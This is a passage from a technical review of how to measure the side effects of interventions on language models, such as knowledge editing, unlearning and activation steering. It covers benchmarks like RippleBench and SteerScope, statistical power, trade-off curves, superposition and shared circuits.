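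In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the score is based on only two answers, so it would not reflect a jump in the probability of a third, such as "Vatican". They also pointed out that the prompts never mention the subject of the edit. After they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2-medium, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" made the model complete the sentence with "Rome".

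The team therefore put the new fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt and scored the models again. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J:

| Model | Original prompt | New fact placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse, so the extra sentence is distracting in itself. But ROME's gap below the unedited model grew from 4 points to 30, and MEMIT's grew from 1 point to 23. Simple fine-tuning also replaced MEMIT as the editor that appeared most specific, although fine-tuning is worse at carrying an edit over to paraphrases.

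The original score is still common, for example in *HiEdit* (2026). Other papers combine a locality score on unrelated questions with a broad benchmark, as *SCAN* (2026) does with MMLU.

Many locality tests compare the edited model's answer with a fixed answer from the dataset, which assumes that the model would have given that answer before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct 2,000 such questions from zsRE, and its answers matched the dataset for only about a third of them. A common score feeds the model the correct answer and measures the share of its tokens that the model would have predicted. This score was almost the same for the questions where the model's answer matched the dataset (40.6%) as for the rest (37.6%), partly because some tokens are easy to predict from the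 ones before them, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit instead, with KL divergence as the simplest option.

### RippleBench

A neighbourhood test and MMLU leave out everything in between. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench, first released in December 2025 and later revised, to measure damage at every distance from the target. They start with the knowledge-delta, which is the loss on one concept c:

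Δ(c) = U(original model, c) − U(changed model, c)

U is any measure of performance, here the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. If a model's accuracy on smallpox falls from 80% to 55%, the knowledge-delta for smallpox is 25 points. The ripple effect at distance x is the average knowledge-delta over all concepts at that distance from the target:

R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x

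Plotting R(x) for each distance gives a curve. To build the questions for it, the team took the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 names the topic of each WMDP question, which yields 584 topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic.
3. Claude extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 different questions.
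4. The original and changed models answer the questions, and the team averages the losses at each distance.

Distance is either an article's rank in the search results or how similar its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is to the target's. For influenza B virus, the top ten articles include other flu viruses, those ranked between 100 and 250 cover other aspects of virology, and those beyond 500 include lists of films. Ranks are not comparable across topics, because the 50th article for a small ethnic group may be off the subject while the 400th for influenza may still be about disease. Words with several meanings also cause errors. For example, the neighbours of Agent Orange include an album and a food dye.

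Paid volunteers checked the distances by picking the closer of two articles. They were right 85–97% of the time when one article was among the ten closest and the other was far away, but did no better than chance when both were far away. It is therefore better to compare broad bands of distance than single ranks.

### Reading the curve

A curve that starts high and falls to zero means the damage stayed near the target. A curve that stays high at every distance suggests that the intervention broke something the model needs for all the questions. A curve near zero everywhere means either that there was little damage or that the intervention did nothing, so the target effect is needed to distinguish the two. Small bumps that appear at the same distance for every method come from the questions.

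Heavy damage near the target is sometimes intended. Someone who wants a model to forget a whole field of weapons research also wants it to do worse on nearby topics, while someone correcting a single fact does not. RippleBench doesn't separate entailed changes from side effects, so the researcher has to decide which nearby losses were intended.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the models that Che and colleagues had released. Six of the eight methods had lowered MMLU scores by only one to five points, while TAR and GradDiff had lowered them by ten and twelve. On RippleBench, all eight markedly reduced accuracy near the target. Accuracy recovered with distance for most methods, but TAR and GradDiff did damage at all distances. The MMLU scores had revealed the two methods that damaged the model in general, but missed most of the damage that the other six did near the target.

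Performance fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on differently worded RippleBench questions about the same or neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. That is possible, but Che and colleagues trained their models on biology papers, not on the WMDP questions, so the models could not have learned to fail those exact questions. The WMDP questions may instead test more specialized knowledge, closer to those papers, than questions written from Wikipedia. Rewording the WMDP questions without changing their content could separate these explanations.

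Another weakness is that the correct answer is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the differences between models, since all of them answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference for certain letters. A broken model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered D would score 8%. Shuffling the options would fix this.

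### Whether the curve belongs to the method

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and got almost the same curves as on Llama. They conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. They ran ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it had never learned the topic, on all three models, so the evidence is good for that method. They ran RMU only on Zephyr, and the other six methods on none of the three.

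Ataee and Triantafillou found more variation between models. They measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights on target text, related text and general text. RMU barely changed this sensitivity in Qwen3-32B. In the Llama models, the sensitivity changed most on target text, and in Zephyr it changed at least as much on related text as on target text. But across 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between target and related text on this measure barely correlated with the corresponding difference in lost accuracy (r = −0.13), so both findings could be true.

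The damage also depends on the forget set. Su and colleagues found that it varied substantially with the topic they deleted, even with the model, method and settings fixed. A published curve for the same method is therefore a reasonable first guess about where damage will occur, but it can't replace a new measurement.

The choice of distance measure may also affect the curve. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), damage was greatest on the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's own representations. Two topics could be far apart on Wikipedia but close together in the model, and a curve based on Wikipedia distance would then show damage unexpectedly far from the target.

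### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right. The standard error, which is the typical error from having drawn these questions and not others, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.4 points. For the difference between two separate scores, it is √2 times larger, or about 2 points. Two separate runs can't reliably detect a one-point loss, because chance alone often produces a difference that large.

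Comparing the answers question by question helps a lot. Most answers will be the same before and after, and only the changed ones carry information about the loss. Say that 30 answers go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, a net loss of one point. The standard error of the difference is now about

√(50 / 1,000²) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 points. That still isn't enough, since a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 10% of the time. But if 5% of answers change, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss takes about 3,100 questions with this method and about 26,000 without it (for a one-sided test at the 5% level).

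In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this approach, known as McNemar's test, on about 25,000 questions and clearly detected a loss of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model. When they reran the original model unchanged, rounding errors switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, so a few changed answers don't prove a side effect.

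The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but five questions about one article are not independent, nor are five paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions when it estimates the error. The equivalent for RippleBench is to resample whole articles.

An evaluation can fail to detect a real loss. If an intervention changes 50 of 1,000 answers, a measured loss of zero is still compatible with a true loss of about 1.4 points. Researchers who use low side effects as evidence should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

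### A minimum set of measures

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on related questions in at least three bands of distance, some of them mentioning the target | Damage is usually largest near the target, and mentioning the target can bring it out |
| A broad benchmark such as MMLU, with results for each subject | It detects general damage, and separate subjects prevent the average from hiding a local loss |
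| Long written answers, and code that someone runs | Multiple-choice questions can miss a model that no longer writes properly |
| KL divergence on general text and on neighbouring prompts | It detects changes too small to alter an answer |
| A second run of the unchanged model | It shows how many answers change for no reason |

If there is time for only one test, questions related to the target are a better choice than MMLU. A model that fails them across the board is probably broken in general, while a good MMLU score is only weak evidence that the intervention did no damage near the target.

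## Comparing interventions at equal target effect

An intervention that changes nothing has no side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers. One of them, AUSteer, didn't make the concept any more prominent in the answers of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. It also did almost no damage to the model. The answers stayed as relevant as before and lost less fluency than with all but one of the other methods.

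*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which rescales a few single activations that differ consistently between good and bad examples. The paper reported better results than methods that steer whole attention heads or layers, while changing at most 100 activations. In a preliminary test on yes-or-no questions, steering one well-chosen dimension of an attention head raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%. These results can be consistent with AUSteer having no target effect in the test by Yang and colleagues. Multiplying an existing activation can make "yes" more likely than "no", but it may not be able to introduce a concept unrelated to the question. Yang and colleagues also set AUSteer to change only ten activations, which may have limited its effect. Whatever the reason, low damage from an intervention that had no target effect is not evidence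 that it found the right activations.

Side effects are therefore comparable only between interventions with about the same target effect.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

Most interventions have some setting for strength, such as the multiplier on a steering vector, the number of ablated heads or the number of unlearning steps. A trade-off curve shows what happens to both kinds of effect as that setting changes:

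1. Before intervening, fix the questions that measure the target effect and those that measure side effects.
2. Run the model at zero strength and at five or more other strengths, with the same questions each time.
3. Plot side effects against target effect, with one point for each strength.
4. End the curve where the target effect peaks, since beyond that point more damage buys less effect.
5. Compare the curves of different interventions at the same target effect.

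Here is an invented example, in which two interventions each reduce how often a model refuses requests:

| Strength | A: fall in refusals | A: fall in MMLU | B: fall in refusals | B: fall in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 points | 1 point | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Medium | 40 points | 2 points | 30 points | 3 points |
| High | 60 points | 6 points | 50 points | 8 points |

When refusals fall by 40 points, A lowers MMLU by 2 points and B lowers it by about 5.5. The figure for B is a linear interpolation between its two nearest measurements, since there is none at exactly 40 points. Someone who tests A at high strength and B at low strength will instead find 6 points of damage from A and 0.5 from B, and will prefer B.

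If the curves cross, the better intervention depends on how large a target effect the researcher wants. Averaging the damage over the range that both curves cover is convenient but hides the crossing. If B reaches a 50-point fall but never 60, the comparison has to stop at 50, because damage often rises steeply at high strengths and B's curve can't be safely extrapolated.

Giving two interventions the same strength setting does not ensure that they have the same effect on the target. Yang and colleagues varied AUSteer's multiplier from 1 to 200, while the multipliers for many other methods ran from 0.2 to 5. Even a single method can need very different settings in different models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for the widest range of strengths that didn't make the text degenerate, meaning that perplexity rose by at most 20% and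 the text did not become too repetitive. The largest usable multiplier was 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Interventions also need to be compared on the same side-effect tests, because some behaviours change more easily than others. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and had another model score the results on 67 behaviours. The behaviour being measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of the changes, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5–15%. A new method tested on stable behaviours will therefore seem to have fewer side effects than an old method tested on sensitive ones, even if the two methods are equally precise.

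Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help, because many of them may detect the same change. About 64% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' results came from one pattern, in which steering made the answers either more elaborate or more terse. Ten scores that all depend on how elaborate the answers are would count that change ten times. Safety needs separate tests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured nine aspects of safety and found that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others.

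Many published comparisons test each method at only one strength. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues found that Auto Steer lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Prompting left accuracy about the same but changed the target behaviour only modestly. These results are a good reason to avoid Auto Steer at the strength tested, but they don't show how much a weaker setting would have reduced accuracy.

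Testing each method at a single strength makes more sense for someone deciding what to deploy. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), by Ding, Hu and colleagues, chooses each method's strength on separate calibration examples and then keeps it fixed, so that nobody can retune it for each new test. Choosing the strength on separate examples is also useful when drawing a curve, because a researcher who picks the best-looking strength from the final results is partly selecting for chance.

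### Random directions of equal size

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model. To find out how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone, researchers add a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, did this at every strength. They studied whether a model follows its prompt or its memory when the two conflict. To find a direction that controls this choice in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they averaged the residual stream over cases in which the model followed the prompt and subtracted the average over cases in which it followed its memory. They then added multiples of this vector at layer 21 of 28 while the model answered 137 questions. The model knew the usual answer to each question, but the prompt gave a different one.

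| Strength | Answers that follow the prompt | KL with the chosen direction | KL with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 0.181 |

With random directions, the share of answers that followed the prompt stayed at about 45%, but the model's predictions still changed. At each of the five strengths that Gupta and Gupta report, the random direction's KL divergence was 54% to 60% of the chosen direction's.

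The chosen direction disturbed the model more than the random direction at every strength, so comparing them at equal strength may be unfair. But in the table, the random direction at strength 30 disturbed the model more than the chosen direction at strength 20 (a KL of 0.095 versus 0.076), and it still didn't make the model follow the prompt more often. General disturbance therefore can't explain the chosen direction's effect.

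Outperforming a random direction is a fairly easy test to pass. The residual stream in this model has 1,536 dimensions, and the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√1,536, or 0.026. A random vector is therefore almost at right angles to whatever the model uses for a given behaviour. In a small check, Ong and colleagues added random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength, and scores moved by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Directions meant for one behaviour also changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. All of these directions would seem effective compared with a random one, although none was selective.

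A direction that steers some other real behaviour is a stricter control. Both kinds of control test the choice of direction at one site, while random-site controls test the choice of site.

Gupta and Gupta also compared target effects at a fixed limit on damage, which is the same idea with the axes swapped. They required KL to stay below 0.1, a threshold they took from earlier research on refusals. Strength 20 was the largest they tested that met this limit and passed their other checks. To put the gain in perspective, they compared it with the gain from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 75.9%, so steering at strength 20 recovered

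(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) ≈ 35%

of its gain. At strength 30 the figure was 40%, but KL was over the limit. The difference between 35% and 40% is two questions out of 137, so the exact threshold hardly matters here.

The other checks were less strict than they sound, because passing meant only that the test didn't detect damage. At strength 20, the MMLU score fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, which is about one standard error. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, that result is compatible with a true loss of more than six points.

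Gupta and Gupta found that the target effect can also be mismeasured. A natural score is the number of answers that follow the prompt divided by the number that follow either the prompt or memory. But steering can make a model give neither answer, which excludes those questions from the score. When the researchers subtracted their direction from the DPO-trained model, 41% of its answers followed neither source or didn't clearly choose one, compared with 27% under a random direction. Keeping a fixed set of questions in the denominator changed one estimated effect from −4.0 to −16.2 points and removed a false bump from the curve of effect against steering strength. Any score that excludes unclear answers could have this problem.

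### One score for everything

Many researchers prefer to combine target effect and side effects into one number. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts this way. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

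overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the weakest score than the ordinary average does. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the concept's name over and over.

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give the same overall score, 1.5, as scores of 2, 1 and 2. In the first case, the concept is only partly present but the answer is otherwise perfect. In the second, the concept is fully present but the answer has drifted off the subject. The overall score therefore doesn't distinguish a weak intervention without side effects from a strong one that damages the answer.

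This affects real rankings. Yang and colleagues tested A-PSR, a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect by adding vectors at every layer, on Gemma-2-9B-it. It improved AxBench's overall score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for an actual prompt, but lost about five times as much relevance. A-PSR scored higher overall because its stronger expression of the concept outweighed its greater loss of relevance.

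Prompting scored highest in AxBench's original comparison, and methods using sparse autoencoders scored poorly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, which researchers hope correspond to separate concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought the performance of these methods close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, by using labelled data to choose the features. A poor score on AxBench may therefore come from a badly chosen feature rather than from the method.

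AxBench also doesn't test abilities that have no effect on the judged answers. A steered model could write relevant, fluent prose about bridges but no longer be able to do algebra.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a larger set of tests, to fill that gap. They used two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, to compare 19 activation-steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. As a control, they built a steering direction from examples with shuffled labels.

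SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the concept score from AxBench, and three others measure how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Quality of answers | Fluency and relevance, as in AxBench |
| Abilities | Tests of knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics and following exact instructions |
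| Safety and reliability | Truthfulness, two measures of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones |

To combine the eleven, the team divided each loss by the range of the metric and took the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) × Σ (loss on the metric / range of the metric)

A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range. If relevance falls by 0.4 on its 0-to-2 scale and nothing else changes, the composite is 0.2/11, or about 0.018. Gains count as negative losses, so they offset damage elsewhere. A model too broken to give a dangerous answer would score better on the metric for harmful requests.

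For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the target effect. At the strength with the best AxBench score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that trained their intervention usually had better trade-offs than those that computed a direction straight from activations.

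Some of the methods happened to have almost the same target effect on the larger model, which makes their damage easy to compare. These results are for 50 concepts and English prompts, with each method at its best strength by AxBench's overall score:

| Method | Where it intervenes | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-PSR | Layer 20 | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
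| LoReFT | Four layers | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| ReFT-r1 | Layer 20 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| HyperSteer | Layer 20 | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
| A-PSR | Every layer | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| Prompt written for the concept | Nowhere inside the model | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | Nowhere inside the model | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |

S-PSR, ReFT-r1 and HyperSteer all intervened at layer 20 and had nearly equal target effects, but ReFT-r1 lost almost three times as much relevance as S-PSR. Since the layer was the same, the difference must come from the vectors the methods learned or from how they applied them.

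A-PSR, which acts on every layer, had a larger target effect and did less damage than S-PSR, which applies the same method to a single layer. This was true on both the larger and the smaller model, so confining an intervention to fewer layers doesn't necessarily reduce its side effects. S-PSR may have done worse because it acts on layer 20, which could be the wrong place for many concepts. Yang and colleagues used that layer in both models because several existing methods did, although it is about halfway through the larger model and three-quarters of the way through the smaller one.

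Every activation method with a larger target effect than the concept-specific prompt also had larger composite side effects. A-PSR and several others expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, and an adjustable method can reach target effects that a single prompt can't.

The composite weights all eleven metrics equally, and that choice could have produced this result. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. No method beat the prompt in 99.8% of them on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When they put most of the weight on a few metrics, those figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities could therefore find a method that beats prompting.

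The best method also depended on the metric, so a single benchmark would have missed much of this variation. Rankings of the methods by different side effects agreed fairly well on the larger model and less well on the smaller one. The main exception was refusals of harmless requests, which correlated weakly or even negatively with most other metrics.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. On the smaller model, MMLU accuracy rose slightly at some low strengths. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, the reversed direction should have produced them too, so the steered concept probably interacts with what MMLU measures. An unexpected improvement is still a side effect and counts as evidence against selectivity. Because gains and losses cancel in a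 composite score, it is useful to report the average absolute change alongside it.

A trade-off curve drawn from English prompts may understate side effects in other languages. The team tested every method with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, 13 methods improved AxBench's overall score by at least 0.1 in English. Most of these had about the same effect on the concept in the other languages, but 11 of the 13 reduced relevance more than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. A method that adds the difference between two averages, as Gupta and Gupta did, reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages.

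### What prompting means for localization

Prompting had one of the best trade-offs in SteerScope, even though writing a prompt doesn't require choosing a layer, head or direction, or having a theory of where the model stores a concept. A researcher can therefore get a large target effect with few side effects without localizing anything.

This is a problem for treating a good trade-off as evidence of the right location. In the earlier odds calculation, the strength of low side effects as evidence depends on how rarely they occur when the site is wrong. Prompting has no site, so it isn't an example of a wrong one, but it shows that selectivity can come from the rest of the model. If someone asked a model to pretend that it can't add, it would stop adding and would probably still be good at French, but this wouldn't show that the request had found the part that does addition.

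A good reply is that prompting may work so well because it engages the model's own mechanism. Training has taught the model to talk about a concept when asked, in fluent sentences that fit the question. A steering vector may instead push activations into states that the model rarely reaches by itself. On this view, prompting has few side effects because it is faithful, so the link between side effects and faithfulness still holds.

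I think this reply is right about what low side effects could show, but it doesn't rescue the inference to a location.

Even if a prompt uses the right mechanism, its author still doesn't know where in the network that mechanism is. The prompt may also engage a general instruction-following mechanism, which then activates the concept. A researcher looking for the concept itself would want a later step in the computation.

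Gupta and Gupta's results fit the idea that prompts and steering vectors work partly through the same mechanisms. A prompt designed to make the model trust its context raised the share of answers that followed the context to 55.5%, close to the 56.9% from steering. Using both gave 60.6%, which was not significantly better than the prompt alone (p = 0.118). A larger combined gain would be likely if the two used entirely separate mechanisms, but 137 questions are too few to rule out such a gain.

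A more direct test is to leave the prompt in place and ablate the proposed site. If the prompt stops working while the model can still follow unrelated instructions, the site probably carries something the prompt's effect depends on. If the prompt works as well as before, either the site isn't part of the mechanism or the model can produce the same effect another way. Gupta and Gupta ran a similar test with DPO training in place of a prompt. Subtracting their direction from the trained model removed most of the gain from DPO, which is better evidence for the direction than its low side effects are.

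Trade-off curves can still help with localization when the interventions differ only in their site. A researcher can apply the same method at several layers, adjust the strength at each one until the target effects match, and compare the damage. Differences between methods, such as the one between S-PSR and ReFT-r1, then don't confound the comparison. The plot should also include prompting as a baseline. If the best layer does no better than a prompt, its good trade-off alone is little evidence that the mechanism is there.

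## When side effects are large: wrong site, shared parts or a crude intervention

Suppose a researcher ablates some attention heads to stop a model from adding numbers, and the model also becomes much worse at French. There are four possible explanations. The most obvious is that these were the wrong heads. Alternatively, the heads may do addition and also help with French. The ablation may also have put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which could disrupt French whatever the heads do. Or the heads may be right and the change too large.

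Further tests can often tell these explanations apart, because each one predicts a different result when the researcher changes one part of the experiment.

### Narrowing the site

If a site contains the mechanism along with many unrelated parts, intervening on a smaller site within it should preserve the target effect and avoid most of the damage. Researchers can check this by splitting the site into pieces, intervening on each one and measuring both the target effect and the damage. They need both measurements because a drop in damage is little evidence of a better site if the target effect drops too.

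Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much the size of the pieces matters. They looked for the circuits behind six tasks in five language models, where a circuit is the set of components a model relies on for a task. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP layer affected the answer. The task's circuit was the set of components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks.

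When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole heads and layers, zeroing a task's own circuit hurt that task only slightly more than zeroing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they scored components. When they used single MLP neurons instead, the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. Whole heads and layers were therefore too coarse to isolate most tasks. The neuron circuits were more selective but less complete, typically including only about 4% of the neurons listed for any one example.

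The same study narrowed the circuits without changing the size of the pieces. It compared the tasks in pairs and zeroed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, so the original site had been too broad. For each of the other five tasks, zeroing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

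If restricting the intervention to part of the site doesn't reduce the side effects, the whole site may be wrong. For example, an intervention that stops a model from reading digits will also stop it from adding, but no part of that site will stop addition alone. The next step is to apply the same method at other sites, adjusting the strength to keep the target effect equal. If intervening at another site does much less damage, the first site was probably a poor choice. If every effective site damages the same abilities, those abilities may share parts with the target.

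### Superposition

A model may share parts between abilities because it has more to represent than it has room for. Researchers call a property such as "this text is in French" a feature, and often assume that each feature has its own direction in the model's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up others, an effect called interference.

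A small example shows how interference causes side effects. Take two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- cats: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

A French text about neither cats nor chess has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). A researcher who wants to ablate the cat feature sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 0.87). The strength of the French feature falls from 1 to 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, so it loses a quarter of its strength even though the researcher removed exactly the right direction. In general, the share lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so most overlaps can be much smaller than this.

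Researchers disagree about how common superposition is. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons in an early image model that appeared to have several unrelated functions. Cammarata instead blames the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools. If Linsefors is right, interference is a greater risk when steering the residual stream than when ablating neurons.

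But ablating a neuron can cause side effects even without superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has one clear function, but ablating it to erase the first fact could still weaken the second.

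### Circuits that several tasks use

Whole groups of components can also serve more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, which helps determine which word later heads copy into the answer.

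The shared heads also seem to work similarly in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

Someone who ablates the copying heads to stop the model from naming Matthew will therefore probably damage its answers about colours. Whether this counts against the intervention depends on what the heads are claimed to do. The damage is an entailed change if they are supposed to copy a word from a list of options, but a side effect if they are supposed to identify people who receive things. In the second case, it suggests that the description of the mechanism is too narrow, even though the heads are the right ones.

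It is less clear how many components unrelated tasks share. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that unrelated tasks often use different attention heads, while similar tasks share many. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions. Both results may hold, because the first concerns attention heads and the overlap in the second came largely from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers. Ablating a whole MLP layer is therefore likely to damage many abilities, even if the layer also contains the target mechanism.

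Two tasks can also use the same head differently. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about arrows between points in a graph, then asked about one of them. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, adding a vector at an early layer changed which fact the model used to answer the same written question. The same later heads then responded to different facts and affected other components differently. Ablating such a head would damage both tasks, but changing only the signal that one task sends through it might not. If a finer intervention at the same site keeps the target effect and does less damage, the site was shared and the ablation was too crude.

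### An experiment that varied entanglement

Most evidence that shared parts cause side effects is indirect, because researchers can't easily change how much sharing there is in a finished model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models with different amounts of sharing, then tried to make each one forget biology and measured the damage to everything else.

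The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same English Wikipedia articles. Biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, which they used only for testing. Nearly everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from other knowledge, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that other researchers had developed for removing knowledge. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on biology articles updated only the weights in these parts. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts so the model had to learn to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

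The six models were trained with this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. On three measures of distance, more masking moved the models' representations of biology text further from those of other text. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the three models with the least masking formed a more entangled group than the other three.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without using any information about where the biology was. They tried four to six settings per method and ran each setting five times. To compare the models fairly, they looked at the damage when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5:

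| Method | How it works | Damage to retained text, most entangled model compared with least entangled ones | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Makes biology text less likely, especially tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | Pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
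| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text towards random directions and holds them steady on retained text | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

The result for WGA is the most convincing. RMU damaged retained text about a hundred times less than WDR did, so even a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled ones. WDR never trains on the biology text, which may be why separating biology made little difference to it.

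This is good evidence that the same method can do several times more damage in one model than in another for the same amount of forgetting. Someone who saw only the most entangled model might wrongly blame the damage on the choice of weights.

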